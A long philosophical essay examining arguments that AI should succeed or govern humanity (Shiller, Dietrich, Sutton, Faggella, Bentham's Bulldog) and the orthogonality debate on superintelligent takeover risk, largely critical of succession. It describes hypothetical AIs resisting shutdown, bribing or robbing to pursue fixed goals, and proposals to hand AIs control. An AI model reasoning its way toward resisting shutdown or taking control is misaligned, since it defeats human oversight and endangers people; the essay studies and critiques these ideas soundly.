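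The most careful argument is the philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), which begins with two assumptions that he doesn't try to prove. The first is that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally. Such minds could be conscious, fall in love and enjoy the beauty of a theorem. The second is that designers will find it fairly easy to leave out our defects. We age, want things we can't have and treat one another cruelly because evolution shaped our ancestors to survive, not to be happy.

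Shiller then adds a moral principle he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. Under it, we should make future generations much better off when we can do so with fairly little sacrifice, even if our choice changes who those future beings are.

The last clause deals with a well-known puzzle. Suppose a society uses up its oil and soil for its own comfort. Its choices affect who meets whom and when they have children, so the people living in the depleted world two centuries later would not have existed if the society had been more careful. If their lives are still worth living, it is hard to say that the society made any of them worse off. Most people still think it acted wrongly. They accept what Shiller calls the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, that we shouldn't benefit ourselves if doing so puts a far greater burden on future generations, whoever they turn out to be.

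Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this ban on harming the future should also accept a reason to benefit it. When our choices determine who will exist, we are choosing between populations, not raising or lowering the well-being of particular people. A rule against choosing the worse-off population is therefore also a rule in favour of choosing the better-off one. Shiller adds that most policies with long-term effects do some harm. If only harms counted, a policy that made a million future lives much better and a thousand slightly worse would be wrong.

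Shiller argues that human lives are far from the best possible and that artificial lives could come much closer. Shiller also argues that our limited land, energy and raw materials would do more good if we used them for artificial creatures, and concludes that "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" once such creatures can have much better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently.

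Shiller argues for replacing humanity without killing or coercing anyone. Humanity could die out because people chose to have artificial children instead of natural ones, or because each generation was much smaller than the one before. The last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" to do, not that it would be wrong to refuse, since people may have a right to decide what kind of children to have. In a footnote, he says it's about as plausible that we should replace all other animals too, because life in the wild involves so much suffering.

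### Three objections and a way out

One of the three objections Shiller considers is that our imperfections make our lives better, because achieving something brings little satisfaction without any risk of failure. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections were good for them, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if our own lifespan and weaknesses were exactly the best ones. We also don't try to give children weaknesses for their own good, for example by teaching them to manage money badly so that they will appreciate being solvent later.

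Another objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller thinks it will probably be easier to build new creatures than to repair bodies and minds that weren't designed to be repaired. Even perfected humans would need food, and farming already takes up a large part of the Earth's surface.

The remaining objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than people do, and that humans have been terrible for natural diversity. He also doubts that it is fair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety. If the species has value in itself, he suggests keeping a token number of humans in small communities. Although his thesis refers to extinction, he thinks this compromise is within its spirit.

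Shiller expects artificial minds to equal or surpass ours, but he bases their claim to succeed us on how good their lives would be, not on their intelligence. A superintelligent machine that felt nothing would therefore have no claim, while a creature slightly less clever than we are would have one if its life were much happier and took fewer resources to sustain. Intelligence may help to make a life good, but it matters in this argument only to the extent that it does so. Shiller doesn't need a scale of intelligence, but he does need some way to compare well-being between very different minds, which may be just as difficult.

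Shiller's premise also applies between groups of humans. Suppose one population has a painful hereditary disease and its neighbours don't. By his reasoning, the first population has a moral reason to stop having children and leave its land to the second. He could repeat that nobody may force them to, but most of us would deny that they have any such reason, because we don't usually think a place in the world should go to whoever would enjoy it most.

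The condition that living people lose little is also harder to meet than Shiller suggests. He considers whether the last humans would be comfortable and have company, but many people care about what happens after their deaths. Someone who hopes that her grandchildren will speak her language and keep her traditions would lose a great deal, even if she had a pleasant old age. Shiller regards our attachment to our own species as a bias, like bias towards our own sex or race.

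Shiller acknowledges that readers may take his argument as a *reductio*, which discredits its own assumptions by showing that they lead to an unacceptable conclusion. Readers who are sure the conclusion is wrong should then reject one of the assumptions. They could hold that we owe future generations little, but he says few philosophers accept this. They could hold that humans have some irreplaceable value, but he can't find a convincing candidate. Or they could deny that artificial minds are possible, or that we could ever know we had created one.

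He calls this last position "very reasonable", especially the doubt about knowledge, but warns that it leaves the moral question unanswered. The doubt matters a great deal in practice because replacement would be hard to reverse. If machines that acted happy but felt nothing replaced humanity, nobody would be left to notice that all the well-being in Shiller's calculation was missing.

### Dietrich's argument from human wrongdoing

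The philosopher Eric Dietrich had reached a similar conclusion ten years earlier, in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), from a premise about virtue. He starts with the harm that people do to other species, calling humans "asteroids," and cites the biologist E. O. Wilson's estimate that half of all species would be extinct within a century if people kept destroying the biosphere at the 2002 rate.

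People also harm one another, and Dietrich thinks education can't do much about it because evolution produced many of our worst tendencies. He cites research that found having a stepfather is the best predictor of child abuse. He compares this with langur monkeys, whose males kill the infants of the previous dominant male when they take over a group.

So far this is an argument for human extinction with or without machines. Dietrich brings in machines because he thinks art and science are worth preserving and used to justify our continued existence. He argues that if we could build machines that carried on the best of what we do and followed our best moral theories, we would no longer have that justification. He calls these machines "Homo sapiens 2.0" and says that after building them we should "exit, stage left".

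Dietrich's evidence counts against any argument that machines should succeed us just because they are more intelligent. He says that intelligence is the only important difference between us and other species, and that we are a disaster for them. More intelligent machines with the same vices would presumably be a greater disaster.

His argument depends on the premise that beings who behave badly should give up their place to beings who would behave better. This seems too harsh, because the people who would never exist as a result haven't done anything wrong. It also isn't clear why extinction would be necessary. If we could build reliably good and highly capable machines, they could help us protect other species and one another. Evolved tendencies also aren't necessarily fixed. Homicide rates differ more than tenfold between countries, although their people share the same evolutionary past.

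Dietrich spends much of his essay on the objection that his machines would lack awe, because they would be given a complete scientific outlook without ever having believed that thunder was Thor's hammer. Without awe, they might be excellent stewards of the planet but produce no art and no great science. He replies that the problems of philosophy would give them plenty to wonder at, since people still dispute Aristotle's views on them.

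This reply creates a difficulty for his proposal. He expects the machines to puzzle over, among other problems, whether actions are right because of their results or because of the kind of actions they are. If nobody knows the answer, the machines' designers won't know which moral theory to build in. The answer could even determine whether humanity ought to give way to the machines.

### Sutton's next stage of the universe

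Sutton's four steps towards succession were all predictions, but he also thinks we should welcome the result. In his interview with Patel, he took what he called "the point of view of the universe". Stars formed from dust, planets formed around stars, and life arose on a planet. Living things replicate, so parents can make an intelligent child without understanding how intelligence works. Sutton believes we are now entering an age of design, in which minds understand how other minds work and can change them at will. He thinks we should be proud of starting it. In a February talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) likewise called AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe".

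One can accept all of this and still want humans to stay. Even an inevitable step may be a bad one, as growing old often is. The later stages in Sutton's account also didn't replace the earlier ones. Stars kept shining after planets formed, and planets remained after life appeared. If designed minds are the next stage, we might expect them to exist alongside us for the same reason. Today's language models also don't clearly belong to the age of design, because even their developers don't fully understand how they work.

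Sutton also challenges the idea that humans are entitled to the future because "we are here first". He thinks humanity's record is poor, which makes him open to change. Patel replied that the Bolshevik Revolution was a change too, and that Russians who disliked the tsar still had good reason to ask what would come next. He added that the Nazis were human, yet we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. This also answers the *Wall Street Journal* essay's question of why smarter beings shouldn't be more powerful. Whether they should be depends on what they would do with the power, which we can't infer from their being smarter.

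Sutton does accept one important restriction, that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his remark, which Torres quotes in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, that AI may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. If most people don't want to be displaced, a voluntary succession won't happen. Sutton could reply that nobody needs to vote for it, because power will shift gradually as people choose to rely on AI. But some people would then lose their influence through other people's choices.

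Another of Sutton's arguments concerns how we should treat the machines. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that it may be better to regard some of them as citizens. In his February talk, he recommended decentralised cooperation with AI over control based on fear. But this argument supports sharing the world with machines rather than leaving it to them, since a new citizen joins a society that others already belong to.

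### Does evolution favour intelligence?

Some people look to physics to decide what future to aim for. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible and has, in his words, "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, quotes notes in which Verdon claims that the universe "exponentially favors" futures where matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy, or disorder. Verdon wants to help this process along. Even if his physics is right, the fact that a future is likely doesn't make it good, just as the fact that the sun will burn out gives us no reason to make it happen sooner.

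A more familiar version of the argument holds that evolution favours general intelligence, so machines with more of it are our natural successors. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (August 2026), Klotz challenges the premise that evolution favours general intelligence. Klotz measures evolutionary success by how long a lineage lasts, because measuring it by technology or culture would favour our own species from the start. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million, about 1,500 times as long, and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion.

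Intelligence doesn't seem to have helped in past catastrophes either. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about three-quarters of all species died out. The survivors tended to be small animals that could eat many kinds of food and shelter underground or in water. Mammals evolved larger brains afterwards, as they moved into the places dinosaurs had left. Klotz also cites a 2016 study which found that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. In birds, though, larger brains go with lower death rates. A larger brain may help an individual survive while making its species more vulnerable.

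Klotz claims that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that threatens the species that uses it. People took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. Klotz thinks the danger comes from general intelligence itself, because the power to change the world will always exceed the ability to foresee the results. If so, machines would have the same problem, even if they had good intentions.

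Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Klotz compares one species with whole groups of species. Many species of horseshoe crab have appeared and died out over 450 million years, and mammals as a group have lasted for more than 200 million. Cyanobacteria may be a counterexample to the claim about self-made threats, because some geologists think the oxygen these bacteria released set off a global ice age. The evidence about pregnancies and litters doesn't apply to software. Klotz accepts that the comparison between biological and artificial intelligence is imperfect, and that 300,000 years is too short a period to prove that intelligence is harmful.

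Klotz thinks the strongest objection is that intelligence can prevent extinction. People or machines might deflect an asteroid, which no horseshoe crab will ever do. Klotz replies that no species has yet saved itself in this way, that we have to weigh the possibility against the new dangers intelligence creates, and that so far these dangers have grown faster than our ability to control them. The last point is worrying, but it relies on the history of a single species.

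Klotz's evidence is enough to show that nobody has established that evolution favours general intelligence. It weakens Sutton's argument less, because his stages are about new kinds of thing appearing, not about how long they last. A deeper problem with both versions is that what evolution has favoured doesn't determine what we should do, as Klotz recognises when discussing the limits of evolutionary arguments. The success of bacteria in the fossil record, for example, is no reason to hand the world over to them.

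### Faggella's worthy successor

According to the *Wired* report, Faggella, an entrepreneur who studies the AI market, says the moral aim of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer" to leave the future of life to it rather than to humanity. He doesn't claim that every superior machine should replace us.

Under this definition, it is hard to deny that a worthy successor should take over, because anyone who denied it would not regard the successor as worthy. But the definition leaves open which machines would qualify and whose preference counts. Carson would presumably reject a successor that most of the New York audience would welcome. A researcher from an AI company told Samuel that he would accept human extinction because AI has learned from human writing, so in a sense the human spirit would live on, but many people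 would want more than that from a successor.

Faggella gave a fuller argument in New York. He suggested that the "flame of consciousness", the capacity for experience and moral value, may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is the torch that now carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and experience kinds of bliss that we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

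Like Shiller's argument, Faggella's relies on the value of experience, so it also requires conscious machines. Intelligence might help them spread through the universe, but that would have no value if they felt nothing. The torch metaphor doesn't support replacement, since one torch can light another without going out. Faggella could point out that his definition concerns who decides the future, not whether humans survive, but then he needs to explain why a being with richer experiences would also make better decisions for everybody else.

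Samuel answers Faggella by denying that value exists from a cosmic point of view. She writes that value is "always value to someone", and that we are valuable to ourselves. This is a good reply to Sutton's appeal to the point of view of the universe, but it is less effective against Shiller, who can agree that each creature's life is good for that creature and then ask how many good lives there could be.

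Torres doubts that humans could survive for long alongside posthumans, whether machines or transformed people. Torres argues that beings who had surpassed us in every way would see us as useless and want our resources. This prediction of takeover is meant as a warning. It would help to justify replacing us only if resources ought to go to whoever can use them best, which is close to Shiller's premise.

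### Why such views spread

Kulveit, who believes that these views are false and dangerous, asks why people find them attractive. Many AI developers know the arguments that AI could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good people. Others feel sad that machines may make their achievements obsolete. Kulveit argues that ideas which relieve this discomfort tend to spread, whether or not they are true. One such idea is that AI is humanity's child and rightful heir, which would make its builders heroes and the future good.

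Kulveit thinks people assemble such ideologies from material that is already popular, including guilt about the environment, the struggle against racism, and faith in progress. This fits what Dietrich wrote about asteroids and Moravec about descendants quite well. But he only gives examples of this mechanism and doesn't measure whether people who feel more tension are more likely to adopt the view. One commenter on the essay suspected that most supporters never feel the fear or sadness, because they assume that progress is good.

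Explaining why a belief is appealing doesn't refute it. A medicine may work even if people also find it comforting to believe that it does. Kulveit says at the start that he won't consider whether the ideas are true. Another commenter objected that he should have answered his opponents' arguments before analysing their psychology, and that somebody could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had some similar concerns about "the doom memeplex", the set of ideas that predict disaster.

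Kulveit argues in an appendix that most people want their children to inherit the future, so supporters of replacement would have to use force or trickery. Kulveit also argues that we don't fully understand consciousness or value, and might destroy something important without realising it. Shiller's version avoids the objection about force and trickery, because he rules out force and leaves people free to have children, but it doesn't avoid the objection about consciousness and value.

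Kulveit also accuses supporters of moving between the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable and the bolder claim that the kinds we will get if we do nothing are good. Shiller's argument, if it succeeds, supports only the modest claim, because he assumes his creatures are conscious, kind and happy. A company that trains a machine to win customers or write software hasn't tried to meet those conditions, and making the machine more intelligent wouldn't meet them.

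## Whether greater intelligence brings higher moral status or a right to rule

Shiller based the machines' claim to replace us on how good their lives would be. Intelligence would support that claim more directly if more intelligent beings mattered more morally than we do, or if knowing better gave them a right to rule us. The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice* (2006), imagined visitors who might argue either point.

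### The managerial aliens

Williams's aliens are reasonable, kind and, by our standards, moderately good-looking. They have run peaceful societies much more successfully than we have, and they have found that too much cultural independence makes a society unstable. They therefore propose to manage our affairs and painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our customs. Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters. He then supposes a harder case, in which the aliens, still fair-minded, decide that we can't be reformed and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone.

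Someone who relies only on moral principles that any rational being could share might have to agree with them. Williams asks how she could be sure that any reluctance wasn't another self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left then is "Which side are you on?"

Williams's own answer is loyalty to humanity, which he thinks needs no further justification. He rejects the old belief that humans have a definite importance in the scheme of things, because he denies that there is any such scheme. On his view, humans are important to us but neither important nor unimportant to the universe. For example, we send help to people trapped in a burning building without first asking how well they can reason.

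Critics such as the philosopher Peter Singer want a better reason for special moral status than "it's a human being", such as self-awareness or rationality. Williams asks why those properties should count when being human doesn't. If they count because we value them, then being human should count too, because we also value human beings. If they count because the universe is better for containing them, the argument relies on cosmic importance again. He makes the same point about culture, intelligence and technology. Insects have diversified spectacularly, and he sees no standard outside human life that ranks our achievements above theirs. If he is right, nobody can defend letting machines replace us by saying that the universe is better off with more intelligence in it.

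### Is loyalty to humanity like racism?

Singer calls the preference for humans "speciesism" and compares it with racism. Williams replies that few racists thought a person's race was reason enough for treating him badly. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about his intelligence or character. People who favour humans, by contrast, usually treat being human as reason enough.

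The philosopher Julian Savulescu answered Williams in a 2009 essay subtitled "What Do We Owe the Gods?", which *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) discusses at length. Savulescu considers it an accident that racists and people who favour humans justify their views differently. A racist could treat race as a basic reason and offer no argument, and someone who favours humans could offer a bad one, such as that only humans have souls. Belonging to a species, he says, is just a matter of chromosomes or the ability to interbreed, and has no moral significance in itself. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) agrees that "it's a human being" may seem compelling to us only because we are human, much as "he's white" seems compelling to a white supremacist.

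Grau defends Williams, as does Patrone's *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (2013). Savulescu imagines discovering that half the population is made of silicon. We probably wouldn't be very bothered, and he concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that the everyday idea of a human being has little to do with chromosomes, and concludes that we would count both halves as human.

Grau's reading is plausible, but it makes the boundary less secure. If silicon neighbours count as human because they have always shared our lives, then a machine that lived among us long enough might come to count as well. Loyalty to humanity would then give us a reason to include the machine, but not to leave the world to it.

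Singer himself replies to Williams's argument about an observer, imagined by many utilitarians, who takes everybody's experiences into account equally. Williams argues that taking on all the world's suffering would be "an unendurable nightmare", and that anybody guided by it would annihilate the planet. Singer objects that he has always counted happiness as well as suffering, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect the observer to want the planet destroyed. Grau doubts that the pleasures would console someone who felt all the pain. But a person in agony is a poor judge of whether the world should exist, so Singer's argument is stronger. Williams's more modest claim, that no sane human being could care equally about all suffering, is much easier to accept.

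A more serious problem is that loyalty can lead people to support the wrong side. If humans set out to conquer a peaceful planet, belonging to their species wouldn't be a good enough reason to join them, so some principle of justice has to limit loyalty. Williams knows that lies and violence often accompany group loyalty, and he doesn't claim that it outweighs everything else.

That principle may be enough to justify resistance when the aliens want to remove us. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) imagines an advanced alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources, and asks whether it would have been racist for Native Americans to oppose English colonists who wanted to wipe them out. It bases our right to resist on basic rights to life, liberty and property, which someone can accept without preferring humans to anybody else. Williams's challenge is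 therefore hardest for utilitarians, who cannot appeal to such rights if removing us would produce a better overall outcome. Everyone else would find the offer to manage us harder to reject, because nobody would die.

### Does moral status rise with intelligence?

Our rights would protect us less if the aliens had higher *moral status* than we do. A being has moral status if its interests matter morally for its own sake. A machine without interests therefore has no moral status, however well it reasons. But suppose some machines have interests and reason far better than we do.

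On a *scalar* view, moral status rises steadily with some capacity. On a *threshold* view, everyone above a certain line has the same status, and there may be more than one line. The table uses invented figures for the capacity to reason about what to do.

| | Capacity | Status on a scalar view | One threshold, at 50 | Two thresholds, at 50 and 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 20 | 20 | Lower | Lower |
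| Ann | 80 | 80 | Full | Middle |
| Ben | 120 | 120 | Full | Middle |
| Machine | 1,000 | 1,000 | Full | Higher |

The scalar view puts the machine far above both people, but it also makes Ben count one and a half times as much as Ann. A hospital with one bed would have a reason to give it to Ben because he reasons better. Aristotle similarly defended slavery by claiming that some people lacked the capacity to deliberate and needed masters. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, says he knows of nobody who thinks morality protects people in proportion to such a capacity. Anyone who uses the scalar view to rank machines above people has to accept that it also ranks some people above others. They also need a single scale of ability, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt anyone can construct.

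The philosopher Allen Buchanan defended a single threshold for the moral status of persons in 2009. He holds that persons are beings who can reason about what to do and hold one another accountable, and that their status depends on having this capacity, not on how well they use it. Increasing the capacity would presumably produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being" with higher status. This view has some merit, because once someone can understand a reason and question it, we owe her reasons for how we treat her, and we don't owe more of them to a genius. In *Still unconvinced, but still tentative* (2011), a reply to a critic, Buchanan was still not persuaded that anything could rank above a person.

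If he is right, a machine that could reason and be accountable would be our moral equal. We would have duties to it, but it would have no claim to replace us.

### Could there be a second threshold?

The philosopher Thomas Douglas pointed out that a threshold for moral status can be strong or weak. No improvement above a strong threshold affects status, while very large improvements above a weak one might, though moderate ones don't. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, compares weak thresholds with a language school that puts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal, but one who improved enough would move up. Similarly, all humans might have the same moral status while a machine has a higher one.

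This avoids ranking Ben above Ann, but a defender has to explain why the gap between 120 and 1,000 matters morally when the gap between 80 and 120 doesn't. Saying that the first gap is bigger explains little.

McMahan offers a better one. He imagines "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He suspects Buchanan is right that more of the same capacities wouldn't be enough for higher moral status. However, self-consciousness and the ability to act on reasons seem to have emerged when several animal capacities improved together, and further improvement might produce something else new. Supra-persons might have a kind of free will that people only think they have. Or they might experience another creature's feelings directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which could be a better basis for moral judgement than empathy.

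McMahan admits that these speculations prove nothing, but he finds the idea of a single threshold, with us above it and all other animals below, "too congenial to be true". This is a fair warning. It would be bad for us to have lower status than someone else, but that isn't evidence that we don't.

Agar thinks we should expect to have trouble describing a higher moral status. If the status depends on a way of thinking that we lack, we can't fully understand that way of thinking, because anyone who understood it could think that way. He suggests deferring to beings who can, just as he trusts mathematicians who tell him that 0.999 recurring equals 1.

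Agar's comparison with mathematicians isn't reassuring, because mathematicians can offer a proof and gain nothing if he believes them. Beings who claimed to outrank us would gain a great deal if we believed them. Agar requires them to be sincere, but that isn't enough, since aristocrats have sincerely believed in their own importance. We would need independent evidence that the beings were good moral judges, and their intelligence wouldn't be that evidence.

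The problem with Buchanan's threshold is that some humans don't seem to meet it. Infants can't hold anyone accountable, and McMahan points out that some adults with severe cognitive disabilities have mental capacities no higher than those of some animals. Most people think it would be as wrong to kill these adults as to kill anyone else. Williams's loyalty to humanity covers them without further argument, but a view based on capacities has to either leave them out or add another reason to include them. A theory that ranked machines above us because of their minds would have the same problem, probably in a worse form.

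### What higher status would permit

Even if supra-persons had higher moral status, it wouldn't follow that they had a right to remove us. McMahan notes that most people think it could be right to kill one innocent person if that were the only way to save enough others from being murdered. Suppose saving 1,000 humans would be enough. McMahan suggests that saving 900 or 950 supra-persons might then justify killing one human, while it might take saving 1,100 or even 2,000 humans to justify killing one supra-person.

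Some of this difference may have nothing to do with status. McMahan's supra-persons also live longer and can have much better lives than ours, so they lose more when they die. That could be a reason to save them first even if everybody's interests counted equally.

McMahan's figures leave humans with substantial protection. At 900 supra-persons per human, killing all eight billion of us would be justified only if it saved more than seven trillion supra-persons from murder. Using the land and energy more efficiently wouldn't justify it, and neither would making room for new supra-persons, because beings who don't exist yet aren't in danger.

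A more frightening possibility is that beings with higher moral status than ours could reason about us as we do about animals. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* observes that most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed five sheep instead of one human, and that many think we may eat animals and experiment on them. The same reasoning would entitle higher-status beings to treat us this way only if we are right about animals. McMahan thinks we are badly wrong, since we kill billions of animals a year for what he considers a trivial difference in pleasure between meals.

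The comparison also assumes that the size of the gap in intelligence is what matters. Williams considers a similar argument by the philosopher Robert Nozick, that if we may eat animals because we are smarter than they are, aliens smarter than us may eat us. Williams replies that a meat-eater may be thinking of how much an animal understands, rather than how far it falls behind us. A person who understands her own future and can object to losing it could still do both if a cleverer being arrived.

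Higher status could therefore mean that we should rescue a supra-person before a human when we can't rescue both. Justifying our replacement would require the much stronger claim that our lives count for so little that others may end them, or take what we need to live, to improve the world.

Agar believes that beings with higher moral status are possible, but unlike people who want machines to succeed us, he concludes that we should avoid creating them. He argues that the needs of such "morally needy" beings would take precedence over ours, and that we have no duty to create them. Ingmar Persson thinks Agar is biased in favour of humans and that it would be good to create such beings. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea that they are possible but also disputes that creating them would be wrong. Greater intelligence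 alone would not give a machine higher status, because a machine that had crossed no new moral threshold would still be our moral equal.

### "What makes you boss?"

Moral status is different from authority. A baby's life deserves as much protection as a judge's, but the baby has no authority to sentence anyone. So even a machine that had higher moral status than we do would need some other basis for ruling us, and the one usually suggested is that it would know better.

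The idea that greater intelligence brings a right to rule goes back at least to Plato, who wanted philosophers to be kings. In his 2008 book *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund grants that some people know more than others about what a government should do. He denies that this gives them a right to rule, and imagines replying to an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs and still have no right to perform it without her consent.

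Estlund defends democracy partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would. But he also requires political power to have a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and he doubts that rule by experts could meet this condition. People can reasonably disagree about who the experts are, and can suspect that any proposed group has biases nobody has identified yet.

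This gives Williams's resisters an argument they can make without mentioning their species. The aliens aren't entitled to take over, even if they are right that their methods would make the Earth more peaceful. They can explain those methods to us, and we can adopt them or not.

### Handing over to reflective machines

In June 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, a moral philosophy enthusiast, argued in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* for letting machines decide. He claimed that AIs could become more virtuous and much more intelligent than people, and fast enough to deal with a world changing too quickly for human institutions. His argument relies mostly on how well these AIs would reflect: they would study moral questions carefully and change their values in response to good arguments, instead of preserving whatever people believe now.

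Under the proposal, people should hand over control only if they have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, have coherent preferences, and are good at philosophy, perhaps in the opinion of professional philosophers. The AIs should also have made good decisions when less was at stake, such as in running a company.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the benefits could be enormous because small moral mistakes become large ones when a civilisation controls the resources of space. If there are moral truths, the best future would follow them. He guesses that a compromise between reasonable moral theories would achieve less than a tenth of the best future's value, and that a future nobody steered would achieve less than a tenth of that. Humans might, for example, ignore the suffering of vast numbers of conscious digital minds, much as most people now ignore the suffering of wild animals.

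Bentham's Bulldog responds to the objection that a handover would disenfranchise people by arguing that we already let representatives decide for us and don't let children vote. But voters choose their representatives and can dismiss them. The proposal requires an AI that is willing to revise its own values, but that willingness wouldn't give us the power to remove it from office. Children also get the vote when they grow up, whereas adults ruled by a superintelligence would never catch up with it.

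Another reply is that if billions of digital minds would benefit for every human who lost a say, the loss might be worth it. This is a serious argument for anyone who thinks that political rights matter only because of their results. But the argument depends on digital minds being conscious, on humans neglecting them, and on AIs being better judges than we are. We can test an AI's judgement on moral questions we already agree about, but the case for a handover depends on its judgement on questions we disagree about.

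Bentham's Bulldog also suggests giving digital minds political rights, which would let them make nearly all the decisions because there would be so many of them. That would be a better answer to Estlund, because their authority would come from equal citizenship, not from superior wisdom. This argument would also apply to digital minds that weren't especially wise. Since software is easy to copy, a company or government could create a majority whenever it wanted, so somebody would have to decide who may create voters.

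The proposal doesn't require humans to disappear. In one version, people would keep control of the solar system and the AIs would decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Estlund's objection has less force there, since nobody lives in most of it, although people could still object to having no say in what happens to it.

The AIs could give advice instead of governing, but Bentham's Bulldog expects people to ignore advice they dislike. If the AIs concluded, for example, that the best future would contain an immense population whose lives were barely worth living, humans who kept control would probably refuse to create it. The AIs' power would therefore make the most difference when people had heard their reasons and still disagreed, which is also when the AIs would most need an answer to Estlund's question.

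Speed is a better reason than greater intelligence to let a machine decide, because an emergency may leave no time to consult people. Passengers already accept that pilots make emergency decisions without consulting them, and a pilot's authority ends when the plane lands.

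## Whether the replacement scenario rests on a confusion about intelligence

Most warnings about takeover, and many arguments for succession, assume that a machine could be more intelligent than we are. Some critics think this assumption rests on a mistake. One objection is that the word "intelligence" changes meaning partway through the usual warning. Another is that intelligence isn't the kind of thing a machine could have in our place.

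### One word, two meanings

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine far better than us at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce modern versions of this warning to two premises and a conclusion:

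1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they wouldn't be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity, meaning that it could cause our extinction.

Without the second premise, one could reply that a superintelligence would be too wise to harm us. The premise is a short form of the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, explains with a graph that has intelligence on one axis and final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, on the other. More or less every point on the graph stands for a possible agent, including a highly intelligent one that only wants to count grains of sand or make paperclips. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as that a very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and that an intelligent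 agent with an urgent desire to become unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to any given end. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but says the man could still be highly intelligent, because he could be excellent at planning for what he wants.

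Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first is about general intelligence, meaning intelligence like ours but far better in almost every domain. The second is about instrumental intelligence. An argument that changes the meaning of a word between premises is invalid, as in "Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark."

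### Can a machine think again about its goal?

Repairing the argument requires using "intelligence" in the same sense in both premises. If that sense is general intelligence, the second premise looks doubtful. People reflect on their goals and sometimes abandon them. A person brought up to care only about paperclips might one day ask whether they were worth a lifetime's work. If a superintelligence is better than us in almost every domain, Müller and Cannon expect it to be able to ask this too, and they see no reason to think it would keep whatever goal it started with.

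Both premises could instead be about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo is already superhuman at finding good moves and threatens nobody, because it considers only the board. A dangerous version would have to work out that it can't win if somebody switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war.

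They argue that a machine that could widen its frame this far should also be able to ask whether winning at Go is important. They list thoughts that the usual story allows the machine to have, such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and thoughts that it seems to rule out, such as "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They can find no principle that separates the two groups.

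### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but thinks it would rarely change that goal. For example, an AI whose only goal is making paperclips might consider preserving ecosystems instead, but it could compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. If it expected a trillion paperclips from keeping its goal and a million from changing it, it would keep its goal.

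Häggström also distinguishes considering a thought from accepting it. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe it. It could also consider whether killing everyone has "negative utility", and if utility means victories at Go, it would conclude that killing everyone doesn't. It might agree that killing everyone would increase suffering but do it anyway, because reducing suffering isn't its goal.

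A commenter in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online discussion in which Müller and Cannon took part, puts a human in the machine's position. You learn that you are in a simulation full of unconscious characters, while the real human race is in prison. Everybody will go free if White wins a certain game of Go, but will be tortured for ever if Black wins. You would bribe, rob or delete the characters to help White, even though you understood all the thoughts on Müller and Cannon's second list.

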